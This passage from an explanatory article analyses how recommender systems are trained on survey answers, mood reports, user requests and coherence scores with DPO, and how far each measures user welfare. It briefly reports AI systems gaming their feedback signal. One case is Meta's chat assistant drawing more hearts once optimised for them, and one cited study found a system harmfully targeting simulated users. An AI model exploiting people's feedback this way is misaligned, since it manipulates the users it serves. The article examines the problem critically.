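| Users change | Carroll and colleagues found large shifts under multi-step training | The X experiment found that an algorithmic feed changed political opinions, but it didn't test whether the system gained from this or learned from it |
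| The system exploits users' feedback | Williams and colleagues found harmful targeting of simulated users | Han and colleagues found more hearts and more unnecessary goodbyes after one round of training |
| Creators adapt | Clementson argues that ranking changes supply | None of these experiments measured it |

Companies have measured parts of these loops, but none of the experiments in the table followed a full loop through repeated rounds with real users. Yang and colleagues explain that such studies are hard to run, control and repeat because each algorithm keeps changing the environment that produces its next data.

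An ordinary A/B test also underestimates the effect of the feedback loop if both versions train on the same pooled log. Suppose version 1 shows mostly pranks and version 2 shows a mixture. When the company retrains both on everyone's clicks, version 1 learns from the varied data that version 2 collected, and version 2 learns from clicks on the extra pranks that version 1 showed. This shrinks the difference between the two versions.

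To measure the data loop, a company would have to keep the two groups' training data separate for several rounds and track the variety of what each group sees. To measure changes in taste, it would also have to show both groups the same neutral selection of videos at the end, since people can only choose from what is on their screens. To measure the effect on creators, it would need to use different ranking systems in places or language communities that share few creators, because one creator's videos would otherwise reach both groups. It would also have to wait long enough for creators to change what they make.

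## Can the training signal be brought closer to user welfare?

Clicks and watch time can't show whether a user was glad to have watched a video, so the simplest remedy is to ask. Some engineers now train recommenders on users' survey answers, reports of how they feel, or requests in their own words. Others use language models to check whether a logged choice fits what the user usually likes. DPO can use any of these signals, because the engineer only has to change which output is labelled as chosen.

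### A questionnaire inside the ranker

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a ranking model that Kuaishou has deployed for short videos. A small panel under some videos shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the user can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The panel appears only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

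The system shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it less than 2% of the time. With less than one answer per 10,000 views, someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every 100 days. If the engineers simply mixed these answers into the training data, the answers would have very little influence compared with clicks and watch time.

EASQ therefore trains a main network on behaviour with the BPR loss and a separate satisfaction network on the answers with a loss of the same form. Both networks use the model's lower layers and a small add-on module. Only the answers train the add-on, so the large volume of behavioural data can't erase what it has learned. Training the satisfaction network also can't change the lower layers.

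The main network alone ranks the videos, and DPO passes on to it what users said in the questionnaire. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{main}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{satisfaction}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

Ordinary DPO uses a frozen copy of the model as its reference policy. This suits a model that engineers train once, but Kuaishou updates its ranker continuously. Suppose the engineers froze a copy on Monday, and by Friday clicks during a tournament had doubled the main network's scores for football clips. A user then reports being satisfied with a football clip and dissatisfied with a recipe. Compared with Monday's copy, the main network seems to have learned this preference already, so DPO learns less from the answer, even though the change came from other people's clicks.

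EASQ uses the satisfaction network as the reference instead, because it keeps learning from new answers. If *ŷ* is the main network's score and *ŝ* the satisfaction network's, the margin for a preferred video A and a less preferred video B becomes

$$m=\ln\frac{\hat{y}(A)}{\hat{y}(B)}-\ln\frac{\hat{s}(A)}{\hat{s}(B)}$$

Suppose the satisfaction network gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, while the main network gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The margin is −1.39, and it reaches zero only when the main network also scores A three times as high as B. As the reference, the satisfaction network therefore gives the main network a target that changes during training, whereas a frozen copy of the main network would keep it close to its starting point.

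However, the effect on any one pair is small. With β fixed at 0.1, as in EASQ, this pair's weight in training is 0.53, compared with 0.51 if the satisfaction network scored the two videos equally. The user's answer determines the direction of the update and most of its size. The scores are also not probabilities over a catalogue, so DPO's derivation applies only loosely. The derivation also requires two answers from the same person in the same situation. Such pairs must be rare with so few answers, and the paper doesn't explain how EASQ finds them.

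Li and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of traffic, comparing the existing ranker with and without EASQ in two parts of the service.

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| App stay time | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Shares | +2.18% | +2.05% |
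| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, so training on the answers didn't require Kuaishou to give up viewing time. The satisfaction gains are modest. If 60% of answers were "satisfied" before, a relative increase of 0.93% would raise it to about 60.6%. The gains in app time are large by Kuaishou's standards. Li and colleagues interpret them as a sign of lasting value to users, but a rise in viewing over one week can't show that.

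The test covers the whole system, so it can't show what DPO contributed. Offline, removing the DPO loss made the model worse at ranking videos that users had called satisfying ahead of other videos, but the paper gives the size of that drop only in a chart.

Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire against behaviour and found that people who answered "dissatisfied" also watched and interacted less than usual, which suggests that the answers are sincere. But the most useful answers for correcting a reward mismatch are those that contradict behaviour, such as a complaint about a video the user watched to the end. Li and colleagues don't report how common these are.

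### Who answers?

People who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who ignore it. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) found this in a survey inside an online product, where only about 0.6% of people responded and both the response rate and the answers varied between groups. If *r* is the response rate, the error is

$$\text{population mean}-\text{respondent mean}=(1-r)\,(\text{non-respondent mean}-\text{respondent mean})$$

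Suppose 2% of users answer a satisfaction survey and 80% of them are satisfied, while only 60% of the others are. True satisfaction is 60.4%, so the survey overstates it by almost 20 points. Asking the same users more often would produce more answers but leave the error unchanged.

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which engineers also apply to exposure bias. *USM* (2024) trains a separate model to predict whether a person will submit a survey, then gives more weight to answers from people who rarely do. For example, a company might show a question 10,000 times to keen users and 10,000 times to reluctant users. Keen users answer 4% of the time, and 320 of their 400 answers are "satisfied". Reluctant users answer 0.5% of the time, and 20 of their 50 answers are "satisfied".

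The raw satisfaction rate is 76%. Weighting each answer from a keen user by 25 and each answer from a reluctant user by 200 lowers it to 60%, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their group. But the estimate for half the users now depends on 50 answers. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes the common remedy of setting a minimum propensity, which caps the weights. A minimum of 2% here would raise the estimate to 72%, undoing most of the correction.

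Weighting also fails when satisfaction itself affects who answers. If annoyed people in the reluctant group are twice as likely to respond as contented ones, the model can't detect this, because it has no answers from the people who didn't respond. EASQ's losses don't correct for non-response.

Designers have other ways to reduce the problem. Meta shows its Facebook Reels question, "How well does this video match your interests?", to users at random, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Random selection avoids bias in who is asked, but users still choose whether to answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction from a model trained on the answers, but still lists sparse data and bias as problems to solve. The team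 behind an academic news recommender is considering paying people to complete its surveys, and *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) points out that surveys can reach "passive" readers whose behaviour reveals little. A company may learn more about these readers from a survey, even a biased one, than from click data.

### Training on how people feel

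LUCID, a Canadian company, runs music apps for people who want to change how they feel. Its clinical app serves mainly older adults, many with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and its consumer app has modes for energy, focus, calm and sleep. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to improve listeners' feelings directly. Before and after each session, listeners can report their valence (how pleasant their feelings are) and arousal (how alert or energised they feel).

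An ordinary A/B test would expose patients to untested music, and some of them can't skip a song or tell anyone that it distresses them. The team therefore trained the system entirely offline, on logs of 939 users and 57,822 plays.

The first component is a world model, a simulator that takes a listener's history and a candidate song and predicts engagement, a like or dislike, valence and arousal. A utility function combines the four predictions:

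$$R=\lambda_r\hat{r}+\lambda_e\hat{e}+\lambda_v\hat{v}+\lambda_a\hat{a}$$

The second component is the recommender, which first learns to imitate LUCID's old system. This copy becomes the reference policy for DPO. Each song in the log that a listener reacted badly to becomes a rejected output. The world model scores a pool of replacements, half similar to the rejected song and half random, and the replacement with the highest utility becomes the chosen output, so only the rejection comes from a real person and the preference for the replacement is synthetic.

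In the experiment, valence and arousal each had a weight of 0.5, and likes and engagement had none. The table gives the world model's predictions for three policies, including a "greedy" one that always picks the song with the best prediction.

| Policy | Valence | Arousal | Rating | Engagement | Share of catalogue used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old system | 0.480 | 0.433 | 0.866 | 0.765 | 2.9% |
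| DPO | 0.499 | 0.449 | 0.830 | 0.725 | 2.2% |
| Greedy | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.782 | 0.572 | 0.2% |

DPO raised predicted valence by 4.0% and arousal by 3.7%, but ratings fell by 4.2% and engagement by 5.2%. Chan and colleagues consider these falls small and acceptable, although they are slightly larger than the gains. DPO avoided the greedy policy's near-total collapse in variety.

The same world model chose the training pairs and scored the results, so, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the improvement may come from exploiting the simulator. One of their tests strengthens this concern. For listeners who were not in its training data, the world model explained 42.6% of the variation in valence and 37.9% in arousal. When they removed the candidate song from its input, it still explained 40.0% and 37.9%. Nearly all of its accuracy therefore comes from the listener's history, including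 how the person felt before the session. The model seems to have learned little about which song would help, which is what a recommender needs to predict. The old system may have chosen songs so similar in effect that the log has few contrasts to learn from.

The safety checks are sensible. DPO's penalty keeps the policy near the old system, and the team tracks the variety of the policy's recommendations. Before release, they run the policy on unusual invented histories and look for problems such as large swings in arousal, which they can prevent with fixed limits. But this stress test depends on the same world model, so it can't reveal a harm that the model fails to predict.

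The paper describes the system as deployed on LUCID's platform but reports no measurements of how listeners felt under the new policy. Chan and colleagues say an online evaluation under clinical supervision still has to be done. Also, only 5,319 of the 8,784 sessions have a report of how the listener felt afterwards, and people who can't communicate distress are probably among those least able to give one.

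### Who sets the weights?

LUCID's utility function rewards higher arousal, yet the data include people trying to relax or fall asleep. Suppose song P has a predicted valence of 0.6 and arousal of 0.7, and song Q has a predicted valence of 0.7 and arousal of 0.2. With both weights at 0.5, P scores 0.65 and Q scores 0.45, so DPO would favour the more stimulating song at bedtime. If the arousal weight is changed to −0.5, P scores −0.05 and Q scores 0.25, so Q ranks higher. The formula allows negative weights, and Chan and colleagues suggest switching weights according to what the listener wants, but they leave this for future work.

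Even a perfect measure of someone's feelings would not determine the weights, because somebody still has to decide how much pleasure justifies a loss of calm, or how much satisfaction justifies an hour of lost sleep. At LUCID, the choice depends on a product or clinical goal. In EASQ, λ₂ controls how much questionnaire answers affect the final ranking. The engineers compared values of λ₂ by how well the model ranked videos offline, and performance improved as λ₂ rose, then declined. This test finds the value that best predicts questionnaire answers, but it does not show how much those answers should count against everything else users care about.

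*Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) found that people who build commercial recommenders rely heavily on quantitative metrics, and recommended regular user studies to find out what the metrics miss. Another approach is to let users state their own priorities.

### Requests in the user's own words

*Shape Your Feed* describes a system at Meta that lets people request changes such as "less clickbait" by typing, speaking or tapping. A language model turns the requests into a written profile of what the person wants more and less of, and a smaller model scores each candidate post against it. The system removes posts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest by

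$$s=\alpha\times\text{match with profile}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{predicted engagement}$$

Suppose post P has a match of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.4, and post Q has 0.3 and 0.8. At α = 0.5, P scores 0.65 and Q scores 0.55, but lowering α to 0.3 swaps the two scores. Users write their own profiles, but Meta decides how much those profiles count by choosing α.

The predictions of Meta's ordinary ranker barely reflected these wishes. It predicted nearly the same chance of a user clicking "Show Less" for posts that matched the user's profile as for posts that didn't (90th percentiles of 0.208 and 0.199).

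The engineers trained the scoring model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen by majority vote among a panel of larger language models. They then used DPO on preference pairs from user actions, such as dismissing a post or clicking "Show Less", and used the panel to fill in where users had given no feedback. They repeat the DPO stage regularly as new feedback arrives. The table compares the versions of the model on a test set that the panel labelled.

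| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 83.8% | 47.1% | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.2% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 98.9% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.5% |

Accuracy overstates how well all of these models perform because few posts match a profile. The paper's figures imply that only about 3% to 4% of the test posts do, so a model that always answered "no match" would be correct about 96% of the time. Recall (the share of matching posts that a model finds) and F1 (which combines recall with precision) are more informative. DPO raised recall by 4.5 percentage points, finding roughly one in six of the matches that fine-tuning had missed.

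Because the panel also supplied some of the DPO labels, the gain could reflect closer agreement with the panel rather than with users. The final model also reached an F1 of 75.1% on 1,029 human-labelled examples. This is good evidence that it works reasonably well, but the engineers didn't test the version without DPO on those examples.

The online experiment ran for several months with adults in the US and Canada. To focus the test on ranking, Meta turned off typed and spoken requests and offered only one-tap options that a language model wrote for each post. Compared with the existing feed, dismissals fell by 1.70% and dislikes by 2.74%, and consumption of new interests rose by 0.16%. When Meta added the new options without the rest of the system, neither dismissals nor dislikes changed significantly, so the improvement came from acting on the feedback. Neither version isolates the effect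 of DPO, and the experiment doesn't show how well the system handles free text.

A drop in complaints reflects user welfare more closely than a rise in watch time does, but most people will never use the controls. The paper acknowledges that passive users mostly get the ordinary ranking.

### Choices that look out of character

When users never answer a survey or write a request, an engineer can try to interpret their logged choices more carefully. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Than What Was Chosen* that an action film may appear in the history of someone who loves romantic films because a friend was visiting or another person was using the account. DPO would treat the action film as preferred to a romance the user hadn't seen.

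C-APO adds a language model's assessment of whether each item makes sense given the user's history. The model writes an explanation for recommending the item and scores its coherence from 1 to 7. In Amazon shopping data, roughly 30% of the products people chose got a weak score.

Each training example has the chosen item, *c*, and two random items that the user didn't choose. The more coherent of these is the hard rejected item, *h*, and the other is the easy one, *e*. If *m* is the log-ratio margin between two items, the loss is

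$$\mathcal{L}=\ln\left(1+e^{-w_{ch}\beta m_{ch}}+e^{-w_{ce}\beta m_{ce}}\right)+\ln\left(1+e^{-w_{he}\beta m_{he}}\right)$$

If every weight *w* is 1, this is the Plackett–Luce loss for the order *c*, *h*, *e*. C-APO instead calculates each weight from the two coherence scores, after a small text model adjusts them and estimates their uncertainty. The weight is near 1 when the first item is clearly more coherent and near 0 when the second is.

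Park and colleagues claim that this reduces the probability of a chosen item that conflicts with the user's history. But the weights are always positive, so the loss still favours the action film over the romance, though less strongly at first. The average weight between the chosen item and the hard rejected one also stays close to 0.5 over the range of scores that the paper plots, so the weighting is more like halving beta for every pair than separating genuine choices from accidental ones.

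In an offline test on Amazon's fashion category, C-APO picked the customer's actual next purchase from 30 candidates 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for S-DPO. However, the test measures how well a method predicts logged choices, and Park and colleagues question how reliable those choices are as evidence.

SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, also tested it in a live service that showed each customer one recommendation.

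| Version | Times shown | Click-through | Purchases per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random item | 180,080 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Older machine-learning model | 127,830 | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Supervised language model | 6,500 | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| C-APO | 79,500 | 15.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's main comparison is between C-APO and the older model, which got fewer clicks than random items. The supervised language model is a better control because, like C-APO, it shows customers an explanation with each recommendation. C-APO beat it by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.4. This comparison is still imperfect because the supervised model had run for only about two weeks and may have faced different promotions or seasonal demand.

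The click-through gain is very weak evidence of improved user welfare. Park and colleagues set out to make explanations more persuasive, and a persuasive explanation can lead a user to click on a mediocre product. The increase in purchases is better evidence, but the researchers didn't measure satisfaction, returns or regret.

Coherence with past behaviour is also different from what a person values. Someone who has decided to stop buying cheap clothes, or to try jazz for the first time, would make choices that look incoherent because that person is deliberately changing a habit. Seven specialists rated about 400 of the explanations and mostly agreed with the language model's scores (a rank correlation of 0.71), but they judged the logic of the explanations, and no customer said whether the item suited them.

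### Satisfied at what point?

EASQ's question appears while the video is still playing because Li and colleagues wanted to capture the user's immediate experience. The answer therefore measures momentary satisfaction and may miss the difference between enjoying something and feeling better off for it, which Khambatta and colleagues found with news articles. LUCID surveys people after the session, which gives them a little more distance, but neither system follows up the next day.

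Some designers look for survey answers that predict whether people will come back. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes using such a signal in the final ranking stage of a social media platform. In large A/B tests, the signal increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. This is evidence that survey answers about individual posts can predict more than the next click. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, so retention can't substitute for a considered judgement.

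A more direct approach would be to ask people a day or a week later whether their time on the app was well spent. DPO could then compare whole lists, treating the one that led to the better answer as the chosen list. It would be hard to work out which items influenced the answer. LUCID's sessions average fewer than seven songs, and the team still needed a simulator to turn one report per session into a prediction for each song. By comparison, an hour of short videos might contain 100 items. Researchers also know little about how long the delay should be. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* found almost no published work on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time.

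### What happens when the answers become a target?

Feedback can be a reliable sign of satisfaction until a system starts to optimise for it, as Meta found with hearts for its chat assistant. EASQ's question could fail in a similar way. It can appear after seven seconds, so a video with a strong opening and a disappointing end could collect "satisfied" taps from people who would have answered differently a minute later. Creators might also start asking viewers to tap "Satisfied", as many already ask for likes.

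Engineers can guard against this by keeping some evidence out of training. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses EASQ's questionnaire answers as approximate truth to measure how far rankings based on predicted behaviour differ from what users said. *Shape Your Feed* has a separate set of human labels. A platform could also train on one question and test with another. For example, it could train on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" and ask a random sample of users the following week whether they want more like it. If scores on the first question kept rising while scores on the second stayed flat, engineers would know the training signal had stopped working.

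Answers set aside for testing can't also train the model, which is a bigger loss when there are few of them. At EASQ's response rate, a platform with a billion views a day would collect up to 100,000 answers daily and could easily spare a tenth of them. LUCID, by contrast, has only 5,319 reports in total.
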